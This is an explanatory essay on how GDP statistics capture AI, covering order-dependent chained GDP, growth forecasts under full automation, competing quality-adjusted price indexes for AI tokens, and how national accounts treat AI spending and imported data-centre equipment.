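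If everyone had the same "homothetic" preferences and statisticians could track every price and quantity continuously, growth in chained real GDP would match growth in a consistent measure of how much people value their consumption. People with homothetic preferences divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are, so someone with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything.

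Real preferences are not homothetic, since poor people spend a much larger share of their income on food than billionaires do. Trammell and Jones explain that preferences can't be homothetic if people can enjoy each good only up to a limit and can do without any one good. Someone might prefer a full meal to a crumb of bread and one second of music. If both options become a million times larger, the same person may prefer plenty of bread and music to a million meals.

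When spending patterns change as people get richer, GDP growth can depend on the order in which industries expand. Suppose people begin with one unit each of food and entertainment and spend half their money on each. The share they spend on food falls as they get more entertainment, and is 1/(1 + b) when they have b units of entertainment. Output of both goods eventually rises tenfold.

| Order | Final GDP, starting from 1 |
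|---|---|
| Food expands first, then entertainment | 17.4 |
| Both expand together | 10 |
| Entertainment expands first, then food | 6.8 |

Growth in entertainment output multiplies GDP by 5.5 in both the first and the last case. Growth in food output multiplies GDP by 3.2 if food expands first, when it is half of spending, but by only 1.2 if it expands last, when it is 1/11 of spending. All three economies end with ten units of each good, yet chained GDP is more than twice as high in one as in another.

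This is why Trammell told Epoch AI in 2025 that "real GDP is not a quantity". The level of chained GDP depends on an economy's history as well as its current output. In his version of the quartet example, GDP falls even further when the quartets are removed. Measured GDP is then lower than if quartets had never been invented, even though people have only food in both cases.

GDP is still useful for more ordinary comparisons. Trammell agrees that countries with higher GDP are usually better places to live, and that years of higher GDP are usually better than years of recession. He objects to using GDP to compare possible futures, because AI could introduce different goods in each one. Order also matters less over short periods, since spending shares usually change little in a year. A forecast that growth will exceed 30% in some year is therefore less affected by this problem than a forecast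 that GDP in 2060 will be a hundred times today's level.

Even if price surveys measured every improvement in quality correctly, the level of GDP would still depend on the order of events. Trammell and Jones instead propose estimating living standards from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

### Steady growth while every good becomes free

Trammell has another model in which the output of every good eventually becomes infinite, yet GDP growth stays the same. The model has an endless list of goods, each of which becomes free and unlimited at its own date. A good's productivity is 1 divided by the time left until that date, so it rises ever faster as the date approaches.

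The satisfaction people get from any one good has an upper limit. Once a good is free, people take as much as they want, and it no longer has any weight in GDP. They spend their whole budget on goods that will become free within the next period, because everything further down the list is still too expensive. The table tracks a typical good over time, with weights relative to an average of 1 for the goods people are buying.

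| Periods until the good is free | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth in quantity per period | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 460% | 400% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 290% | 400% |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 290% | 400% |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 430% | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,170% | 400% |

Just before a good becomes free, its output grows extremely fast, but people spend almost nothing on it. The two effects cancel exactly, so GDP always grows at 400% per period. A period can be any length. If it is 200 years, GDP grows at a steady 2% a year while one good after another becomes unlimited.

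Trammell compares this to books. Anyone with an internet connection can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so the supply of copies has already exploded. But readers now spend their money on new books, and the explosion doesn't show up in GDP. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since their populations stopped growing quickly.

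Ryo Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023) reaches a similar result without such extreme assumptions. In its model, companies introduce the same number of new goods each year. Each good becomes cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people spend little on very old goods. This is enough to keep measured growth positive and constant forever, even though the number of goods grows only linearly and no good's quantity or quality grows exponentially.

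In Horii's model, official growth tends to understate the gains from new goods, which people may value more than any amount of old ones. Someone who would refuse to live 200 years ago, however rich they would be, has gained more from new goods than any increase in their budget could have given them.

Both models weaken the argument that growth will stay near 2% because it has done so for 150 years. If a regular flow of new goods can produce steady growth, then steady growth doesn't show that some fixed limit holds technology back. In Trammell's model, though, measured growth stays at 2% only if new goods keep arriving at the same pace. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, including the invention of new goods, each period would last 20 years instead of 200 and GDP would grow at 20% a year.

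### Would automation bring enough new goods to slow growth?

A commenter on Trammell's 2025 example objected that automation usually means getting better at making something people can already produce. If the second good had always been possible but too expensive, the slowdown would be ordinary cost disease, and there would be no particular reason for it to begin when AI arrived. Past growth would then be a fairly good guide to future growth. The commenter thought full automation would be an exception only if old and new goods differed extremely in how much people want them or in how fast productivity in making them grows.

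Trammell accepted that his example was very close to cost disease, and changed its title to show that it involved new goods as well as automation. But he still thought that a technology able to replace all human work would probably also create products that nobody could otherwise have made. At 30% growth, the economy would soon be hundreds of times larger, and nobody knows how people that rich would spend their money. He added that he would be surprised if new goods alone lowered growth by more than automation directly raised it, and that they could just as well raise growth.

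Another commenter suggested looking at how companies would make the new goods. In the past, many new products and services needed a lot of human labour, which kept their output from growing quickly. If machines can make the new products from the start, a long slowdown is less likely.

Trammell himself gives a strong argument for extremely fast GDP growth. As in Davidson's argument, the economy can use its output to build more workers, in this case robots that can make everything. If there are K robots and each can build A robots' worth of output in a year, total output is A × K. When the economy invests a share s of its output in new robots, the number of robots grows at the rate

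g = s × A

With homothetic preferences, GDP grows at the same rate. Better technology raises A, so growth accelerates until robots reproduce as fast as physically possible. Trammell bases a rough lower bound on that speed on animals such as octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. At that speed, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow 50,000-fold a year, more than a million times today's rate. He recognises that a shortage of natural resources could stop robots from multiplying that fast, but cites Davidson and Hadshar's argument that they could approach such speeds before then.

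He also argues that robots working 100 times as fast as people could complete the next thousand years of economic history in ten, including inventing goods that people would otherwise have waited centuries for. The argument might fail if some research has to happen one step at a time, or if AI changes which goods people invent as well as how soon they invent them.

Trammell thinks a natural central case is growth at a million to ten million times today's rate if machines automate everything. But his middle 50% range for the peak growth rate runs from ten times to a trillion times the current one. By "peak" he means a rate that lasts long enough for GDP to grow at least tenfold, which would take almost nine years at 30% a year.

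These figures assume that nothing important remains scarce. Trammell gives a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth has risen by more than a factor of ten. The good could be a raw material, a natural beach, a clear flight path for a private jet or the company of another person. Some of these limits exist only because people are willing to pay for the scarce good. If a government banned renting beaches, GDP could explode again, although people would be worse off.

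To find the overall chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate, Trammell adds the two ways it could happen:

⅓ + (¼ × ⅔) = ½

His median forecast is therefore that growth will peak at about ten times the current rate, which is roughly the threshold for explosive growth. He gives close to even odds that GDP growth will cross that threshold, even though he thinks full automation is likely.

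## How price indexes treat quality, and how fast AI services are getting cheaper

AI's weight in GDP depends on its share of spending, but measured growth also depends on the price index statisticians use to convert spending on AI services into real output.

AI companies usually charge developers by the token, which is roughly a fragment of a word. Suppose a law firm buys 100 million tokens a year at $10 per million, for $1,000. The next year it pays the same price for the same number of tokens from a new model that makes far fewer mistakes. If the price index for AI stays at 100, real output does not grow. If statisticians decide that a given level of quality now costs half as much, the index falls to 50 and real output doubles.

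### Two ways to hold quality constant

To build a matched-model index, statisticians record the prices of a set of products, then record them again a month later. They average the price changes, leaving out any product sold in only one of the two months, and multiply the monthly results together. Quality stays constant because they compare each product only with itself.

This works badly when improvements arrive in new products. In the example below, capability is a score for how good an AI model is, and all four models are on sale in June.

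| Model | On sale | Capability | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January to June | 0 | $1 |
| B | January to June | 1 | $2 |
| C | June to December | 1 | $1 |
| D | June to December | 2 | $2 |

No model's price changes, so a matched-model index shows no change over the year. But someone who needed a capability of 1 paid $2 in January and $1 in December.

If model B's seller had cut its price to $1 when model C appeared, the index would have recorded the fall. The matched-model method works well when competition forces down the prices of old products, but poorly when those prices stay the same and customers switch to new ones.

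A hedonic index uses the prices of different products to estimate how much buyers pay for quality. Statisticians collect the price and the measured quality of everything on sale, and fit an equation such as

ln(price) = a + b × quality + month effect

Here b shows how steeply prices rise with quality. The month effect shows how expensive a product of fixed quality is in a given month, and its changes make up the price index. From one period to the next,

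change in index = change in average ln(price) − b × change in average quality

In the example, a model with one more point of capability costs twice as much in both January and December, so b is ln 2, or 0.69. The average price doesn't change over the year, but average capability rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The index therefore falls by 0.69 in logs, or 50%.

The American consumer price index for computers, which is adjusted for quality, fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, or roughly 10% a year, according to Conversable Economist. Few people's spending on a computer fell that much, because people bought better computers. The index tracks what a machine with the characteristics of a 2005 computer would have cost.

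### The precedent of microprocessors

Matched models have already failed for microprocessors, which AI depends on. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2018) tracked microprocessor prices using scores on performance tests to measure quality, while the official producer price index used matched models. According to Zhu's description of the finding in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the official index understated the price decline once the posted prices of existing chips stopped falling as newer chips came out. The index compared each chip only with itself, so it missed the improvement in the new chips.

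BLS still prices software in the consumer price index using matched models, without a hedonic adjustment. In 2023, two BLS economists tested hedonic models for cloud computing, measuring quality by either the provider's own performance scores or the processors' characteristics. They presented the work as something the bureau might adopt later. In 2026, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed experimental software price indexes that use AI benchmark scores.

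Subscriptions add another difficulty. If a chatbot costs $20 a month for two years while the company keeps replacing the model behind it, a statistician who matches this year's subscription with last year's will record no price change, even though the service is different.

### Zhu's price index for AI models

Louis Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, applied both methods to the text and code models that developers pay for by the token. The data include 21,024 posted prices, most of them recovered from archived web pages, for 3,208 models from 86 providers. They exclude image and video generation and consumer subscriptions.

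To measure quality, Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 782 models. No benchmark covers every model, and models eventually get nearly everything right on the older ones, so the study borrows a method from educational testing. Apart from random error, a model's score s on a benchmark follows

ln[s / (1 − s)] = k × (capability − difficulty)

where k measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The scale uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, as its reference, with a difficulty of 0 and a k of 1. Scores of 50%, 73% and 88% on that exam correspond to capabilities of 0, 1 and 2. Ten "anchor" benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models link the generations.

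Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%. All of the hedonic index's decline came from better models selling at similar prices. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs, but capability improved by about 1.5 standard deviations over the whole period, which was equivalent to a price cut of 0.58 a year. Subtracting the price rise from that cut gives the decline of 0.51.

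Most of the fall happened in a few months, with half of it in February and September 2025, when the main new models were DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the two smaller versions of GPT-5. Prices of models already on sale barely moved. The hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026, so the 40% is an average of one year of rapid decline and half a year of none, which makes it a weak basis for forecasting the next few years.

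An earlier version of the study reported a faster fall of 0.73 a year because it included August 2026. Only that month's prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones, which changed the set of models in the data. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so Zhu ended the period in July. A statistical agency that changed its data source could easily create a false price fall in the same way.

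### Contaminated benchmarks

A model can score well on a benchmark because it is capable or because its training data contained the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Zhu looked for signs of contamination by checking whether each anchor benchmark gave consistent results for models from different years. If newer models do much better on one benchmark than their scores on others would predict, their training data may have contained its questions. Six of the nine benchmarks with enough data failed this check. Contamination could explain the failures, but so could other differences between models from different years.

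Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998), but it made the estimated price decline slower. How much slower depends on how the study handles errors in the capability scores.

| Treatment of errors in capability | Annual price fall, all ten anchors | Annual price fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Use many plausible values for each model (main estimate) | 40% | 29% |
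| Pull uncertain scores towards the average for that month's new models | 53% | 30% |
| Ignore the errors | 59% | 32% |

Zhu does not know which treatment is correct. The main treatment probably understates the decline, because it weakens the measured link between capability and price. All three estimates that use every benchmark are clearly different from zero, but only the estimate in the bottom row remains so without the six benchmarks.

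A price index depends on how much better a new model is, which a ranking doesn't show. If the study ignores errors in its capability estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable than another costs 2.7 times as much when the scale includes all ten benchmarks, and 1.6 times as much when six are removed. Average capability rises by about the same amount either way, so the same improvement counts for roughly half as much in the index without those six. If BLS adopted benchmark-based price indexes, the choice of benchmarks could change measured growth even when everyone agreed which models were best.

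In every version, the hedonic index falls at least four times as fast, in logs, as the matched-model index. The evidence that the matched-model index understates the price decline is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of decline.

### Price per token and price per task

Customers want finished work, and the number of tokens needed to produce it can change. If the price per token halves but a model uses twice as many tokens to fix the same bug, fixing the bug costs the same as before.

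Zhu tried to estimate the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The results do not establish that this price fell. One version of the index rises by 0.31 a year in logs, another rises by 0.79 and a third falls by 0.48, but all three confidence intervals include zero. The main weakness is that the testing company Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number in every earlier month.

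The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so the effective cost of using AI may be rising even as tokens get cheaper. Whether a price index should count this as inflation depends on why the agents use more tokens. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens as last year's model to do the same job equally well, the price of that job has risen unless the price per token has fallen by at least 90%. If users give the agent a harder job that last year's model could not do, they are buying more output, so the index should not count the larger bill as inflation.

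Answering benchmark questions is one task whose price has clearly fallen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They measured cost per question, which takes into account any increase in the number of tokens used. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. Across the five benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

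Zhu's data can't be used to test this result, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in the Epoch AI data. The two studies also measure different things. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model could pay far less each year even if the average price of a task across the whole market falls slowly or not at all.

A reader of Roodman and Bye's post argued that completing work in a real company also requires retries, checking and a person's approval. The cost of those steps probably falls much more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions.

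### Korinek and McKelvey's much faster decline

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada reach much larger numbers in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026). They estimate how much AI computing the United States produces and adjust the estimate for quality.

The calculation starts with the electricity that AI data centres use, converts it into hours of chip use based on the power consumption of each type of chip, and values those hours at the market rental price. This gives $37 billion of spending on AI computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, an increase of almost 145% a year. The amount of computing grew faster, by more than 210% a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

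They assume that companies use half of the computing for training and research and half for inference, which means running finished models for users. Little public data exists on the real split.

To measure the price of inference, Korinek and McKelvey group models into tiers by benchmark performance. They track the cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and combine the tiers in a chained Fisher index. A new top tier enters the index a month after it appears. By this measure, the price per token at constant performance fell by 97% a year, so a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens each year. But answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers, which is a price fall of 94% a year.

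If spending rises by a factor of 2.45 and each dollar buys 16 times as much, output rises about 39-fold in a year. Korinek and McKelvey estimate slower growth for training, about ninefold, because they base that adjustment on research showing that the computing needed to train a model of given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Together, the two kinds of output grew by almost 2,300% a year. Their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026) ranks better algorithms as the largest cause of the growth, ahead of more data centres and better chips.

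### "AI GDP"

In the same study, Korinek and McKelvey propose a measure called "AI GDP", which treats all data centres and AI laboratories as an island that trades with the rest of the economy. The island's GDP is what it sells and invests, minus what it imports. In 2025, it sold $164 billion of AI services and invested $110 billion in training models. It imported $12 billion of electricity and $11 billion of human labour, so its GDP was about $250 billion. Imported chips cancel out of the total, as imports do in ordinary GDP.

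| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Nominal AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Real AI GDP (2023 = 100) | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |

Several of these inputs are rough assumptions. For example, the value of AI services is assumed to be one and a half times the cost of the computing used to provide them.

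Real AI GDP grew by about 2,600% each year. With 2023 as the reference year, it reached $31 trillion in 2025, about the same as US GDP. The figure is so large because AI output was much more expensive in 2023. At 2025 prices, the same output was worth less than 1% of US GDP.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality improvements in AI services would have added 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if all of them had passed directly into final output. They call this an upper bound because most AI services are intermediate inputs, so some of the gains may not reach final output.

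Even the upper bound depends on how often statisticians update their weights. AI GDP rose from about 0.35% of American GDP in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. If its share and its output both rose at steady percentage rates, its share averaged about 0.55%. Real AI GDP grew 27.6-fold, a natural log of 3.3, so with continuous chaining it contributed 0.55% × 3.3, or about 1.8 points, including growth from higher spending. A bound of 4 points would be more than twice that. Measuring such a big change in one step can raise the result, as with Wentworth's brass.

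### Do better benchmark scores mean more valuable output?

All the quality adjustments rely on benchmarks, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that benchmark gains may not translate into economic value. Some people use powerful models for simple jobs that an older model could have done, and others use AI for tasks with little benefit. For these customers, a 16-fold improvement in measured quality per dollar could leave them only slightly better off.

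Conversable Economist adds that extra speed and power may become less valuable at some point. If a model already writes acceptable meeting summaries, a better one does not make them many times more useful. A hedonic index partly allows for this, because it values capability by how much more people pay for it. Zhu found that this premium shrank. In the estimate that uses all ten anchors and ignores errors, a model one standard deviation more capable cost 3.5 times as much in the early data and 1.9 times as much in the latest.

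One way to measure AI prices is to fix a benchmark score and track the cost of the cheapest model that reaches it. If the cost of reaching 75% on a science exam falls 13-fold, the measured price also falls 13-fold, whether or not anyone still wants a model that scores 75%.

Price measures based on benchmarks could also understate how fast AI services are getting cheaper, because a benchmark may miss improvements that users value a lot, such as the ability to work for hours without supervision. A hard task that no model could do last year had no price then, so neither a falling price per token nor a falling cost per exam question reflects the fact that models can now do it.

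Korinek and McKelvey are concerned that errors in measuring AI could have a material effect on headline GDP in the future, though they don't claim this has happened so far. Better computer chips made workers more productive, but people still had to do much of the work, which limited how much output the statistics could miss. If AI can replace the workers, that limit weakens.

They also suggest that the price decline could slow at that point. Today, customers compare an AI service with last year's AI, which is much worse per dollar. Once AI can do a whole job, they may compare its price with the wage of a person doing the same job. Prices would then be less likely to collapse, and growth in AI output would show up more directly in spending.

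### Why the estimates are so far apart

Researchers have published many estimates of the price decline, and most of them lie between Zhu's and Korinek and McKelvey's.

The OECD has published two AI price indexes that adjust for model quality. The first, in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025), covers several kinds of AI. According to Zhu, it fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. The second, an update in the OECD's 2026 brief, covers only language models. It fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, so a similar decline took 27 months instead of 22. For text models, the OECD measures quality with a weighted average of four kinds of score.

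Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They also note that much of the improvement in the best scores has come from using more expensive models. Epoch AI gives the same range for reaching a given capability. In its example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Each token cost more with the later model, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

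Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones.

The table converts these results to annual rates.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Posted price of the same model | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |
| Du | Token prices in two market tiers | 2020 to 2026 | 36% and 47% |
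| Zhu, hedonic | All models, at constant capability | Jan 2025 to July 2026 | 40% |
| OECD | Language models, adjusted for quality | Jan 2024 to April 2026 | about 50% |
| André and colleagues | Several kinds of AI, adjusted for quality | March 2023 to Jan 2025 | 58% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark performance | To 2025 | 80–90% |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score | 2023 to 2026 | 92% |
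| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier, adjusted for answer length | To 2025 | 94% |

The largest price falls come from studies that track the cheapest model at a fixed level of performance. Zhu's index covers the prices of all the models on sale, including many that are poor value. Research cited in the study found wide price differences between models of similar capability, which suggests that many customers don't switch to the cheapest one. They may trust a particular company or find it costly to rewrite their software.

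This can't explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability. That price fell by 37% a year for models better than the median in January 2025 and by 57% a year for those in the top quarter, both far below 94%.

The period studied also affects the estimate. Korinek and McKelvey's data end in 2025, before the months in which Zhu found no decline. The price of a given performance level also falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye found a drop of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it. A study that gives more weight to recently reached levels will therefore find a faster decline. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level.

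Longer answers widen the gap between the two estimates. Korinek and McKelvey still find a 94% fall after subtracting the effect of longer answers, while Zhu's 40% fall is per token and doesn't adjust for length. If answers had also grown 2.2 times as long each year in Zhu's period, a 40% fall in the price per token would mean a rise of about a third in the price per answer. This is only an illustration, because the 2.2 comes from earlier benchmark data.

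Weighting may be the most important difference for GDP. Official deflators weight products by spending, but Zhu's main index gives no extra weight to popular models. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a hedonic index fell by 86% a year unweighted and by 95% a year when weighted by tokens sold. This small sample, from a single marketplace, suggests that a properly weighted deflator could fall much faster than 40% a year. But most of the gap between these figures and the main result comes from the choice of models and method rather than the weights.

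Some of the decline may also be temporary. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's post noted that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so customers may be paying less for tokens than they cost to produce. GDP deflators use the prices customers pay, subsidised or not. If the subsidies ended and prices rose, measured real output would grow more slowly than spending. Korinek and McKelvey assume that profit margins have been roughly stable, and cite evidence that AI companies earn a modest positive margin on inference.

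Better hardware explains only a small part of the fastest price declines. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, which on its own would cut the cost of computing by a third each year. On a log scale, that is about a sixth of a 13-fold decline. Factors such as better algorithms, smaller models and competition must explain the rest.

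### What the choice of index does to measured growth

If spending on AI services rises by 145% in a year, their real growth is

2.45 / (1 − price fall) − 1

The table applies this to three of the estimates. The last two columns show how much AI would add to GDP growth if AI services averaged 1% or 10% of final spending during the year and all other output stayed the same.

| Annual price fall | Real growth in AI services | GDP growth, AI at 1% of spending | GDP growth, AI at 10% of spending |
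|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (matched models) | 160% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 40% (hedonic) | 310% | 1.4% | 15% |
| 94% (cheapest model in each tier) | 4,000% | 3.8% | 45% |

Calculated real growth is extremely sensitive to the estimated price decline when prices fall by more than 90%. If the fall were 97% instead of 94%, each dollar would buy twice as much and real growth in AI services would be about 8,000%. The difference between the 94% and 97% figures comes entirely from Korinek and McKelvey's adjustment for longer answers.

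When AI services are 1% of spending, the choice of price index changes measured GDP growth by less than 3 percentage points. That matters for a forecast like Musk's, but makes little difference to whether growth has reached 30%, the threshold for explosive growth. When AI services are 10% of spending, the same sales could produce measured GDP growth of 10% or 45%, depending on the index.

Statistical agencies are more likely to understate price falls than to overstate them. Korinek and McKelvey note that official quality-adjusted price falls of 20–30% a year are unusual even in fast-moving industries such as semiconductors. Moll and MacAskill's bet uses BEA's price index, so if BEA priced AI services by matched models, MacAskill could lose in a year when he would have won with a hedonic index.

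## Where national accounts record AI activity

A better price index for AI services changes GDP only where someone buys those services as final output. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound of 4 percentage points for 2025 assumed that all the quality gains reached final output. A payment for AI can raise GDP immediately, later or not at all, depending on who pays and what the payment is for.

### Four ways to spend $100 on AI

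If a household pays $100 for a chatbot subscription, the payment counts as consumption. US GDP rises by $100 when the company supplies the service, minus the cost of any imports used to provide it. A government department's payments for cloud computing to run a model also add to GDP, as government spending (G), and a foreign company's payments to use an American data centre add to it as exports (X).

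A business that buys access to a model is usually buying an intermediate input. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a BEA working paper (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak 2025), gives the example of a software company that pays $25 to use an AI coding tool for three months and sells a custom program for $100. The AI company's value added is $25 and the software company's is $75, so GDP is $100. GDP would also have been $100 if the software company had written the same program without the tool and sold it for the same price. GDP rises only if the tool helps the company produce more or better software, or frees people to produce something else. Any gain should show up in the software company's profit, but BEA can't separate it from the rest of that profit.

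Contract length also matters. A $25 licence for several years would have counted as investment and raised GDP immediately, so a company that switches from long licences to monthly billing can lower measured GDP without changing what its customers do.

GDP counts spending on a data centre as investment while the centre is being built and equipped, whether or not it ever has a customer. Once the centre opens, its sales count as consumption, exports, investment or intermediate inputs, depending on the buyer.

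Companies can also make AI for themselves. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a telephone company's staff do $50 of AI research and then write $50 of customer-service software. Nobody buys anything, but BEA records $100 of "own-account" investment and adds $100 to the company's value added. An AI laboratory that trains a model is doing much the same. If it spends $60 on rented computing and $40 on researchers, GDP rises by $100 before anyone uses the model. Because the accounts value this investment at cost, a failed training run adds as much to GDP as a successful one.

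| $100 spent on | Category | Direct effect on US GDP | When it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household subscription | Consumption | $100, less imported content | When the company supplies the service |
| A firm's short-term access to a model | Intermediate input | None | Only through the firm's own output |
| Data centre | Investment | About $25, because most equipment is imported | During construction and installation |
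| Model trained in-house | Own-account research or software | $100, less imported content | During the work |

### Why imported servers add so little

The $25 in the table comes from *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) by Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard. Furman assumes that foreign producers supply about 90% of the computers that go into American data centres, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction, or about 75% of the whole buildout.

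| $100 spent on | Change in investment | Change in imports | Net effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | +$100 | +$90 | +$10 |
| Communications equipment | +$100 | +$80 | +$20 |
| Construction | +$100 | +$10 | +$90 |
| The whole buildout | +$100 | +$75 | +$25 |

Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips but does not manufacture them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that factories in Asia make most of the chips and that other companies, many of them in Asia or Mexico, build them into servers. In the first quarter of 2025, American investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 104%, and imports of computers and parts grew by 236%.

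The subtraction works only if statisticians classify the equipment correctly. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy warn that statisticians may record some AI servers as intermediate inputs. An imported $100 server would then count as −$100 in imports with no matching investment, and GDP would be $100 too low. American GDP could also miss part of the value of chip design if statisticians don't record all of the companies' income from it as exports. This would be roughly the reverse of what happened in Ireland, where relocated patents raised GDP.

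The import adjustment doesn't affect world GDP, because the $75 of foreign equipment counts as output in the countries that made it. The adjustment matters for a forecast of American growth, such as Musk's, but hardly at all for a forecast of 30% world growth.

### How much of American growth has come from AI?

Early estimates of AI's contribution to growth that ignored imports were very large. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's September 2025 calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year. S&P Global attributed 80% of the growth in private domestic demand in the same period to data centres and related high-tech spending, and J.P. Morgan put AI's contribution at 1.1 percentage points of GDP growth.

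A large share of growth can be a small amount of output when growth is slow. Growth in that half-year averaged about 1.6% at an annual rate, so 92% of it was about 1.5 percentage points. If growth had been 3%, the same 1.5 points would have been half of it. Furman also said at the time that the economy would not really have stood still without the boom. According to Fortune (2025), he thought lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the loss.

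Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from technology investment, which reduced the investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put this at around 20% of growth over the nine months, although the quarterly figures imply about 15%. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters.

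They also summed the value added by technology industries, instead of the spending on their products. This gives 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the first half of the year. The figures are higher because they include what existing data centres and software companies sell, while the spending method counts only new investment. But they also include a lot of ordinary computing. More than half of the second-quarter contribution came from "computer systems design and related services", a category that covers far more than AI.

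| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, September 2025 | First half of 2025 | Technology investment, including imports | 92% of GDP growth |
| S&P Global | First half of 2025 | Data centres and high-tech spending, including imports | 80% of growth in private domestic demand |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, spending | First three quarters of 2025 | Technology investment minus technology imports | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
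| Carpinelli and colleagues, value added | First two quarters of 2025 | Output of technology industries | 0.5 and 0.7 points |
| Federal Reserve economists | First quarter of 2026 | AI spending, with imports as a drag | 0.73 points |
| Furman, November 2026 | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Simulated effect of the data-centre buildout | GDP 0.3% higher in total |

Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen of the Federal Reserve Board made the estimate for early 2026. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), GDP growth that quarter was 2.1%, and net imports of computers and parts alone took 0.45 percentage points off it.

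Furman's latest estimate, unlike his first, compares the economy with what it would have been if the buildout had never happened. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, by the third quarter of 2026. He counts only the spending above the 2015–2022 trend, which came to 1.3% of GDP. Imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that, leaving 0.3. He then ran the spending through FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, in which extra demand also leads the Fed to raise interest rates. GDP came out about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the buildout, equivalent to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year since mid-2024.

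Adding the rise in share prices that accompanied the buildout brings the total to about 0.6%. Neither figure includes productivity gains from using AI. The model may also understate the effects. Furman notes in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to show small responses, partly because its parameters come from calm periods. But trade data suggest that the import share could exceed 75%, which would make the true effect smaller.

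### Will data centres' sales soon matter as much as their construction?

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack with 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land and building. Cloud companies quote rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. At those prices, a fully used rack pays for itself within a year, so the researchers think a year's sales from new data centres should be about as large as the investment in them.

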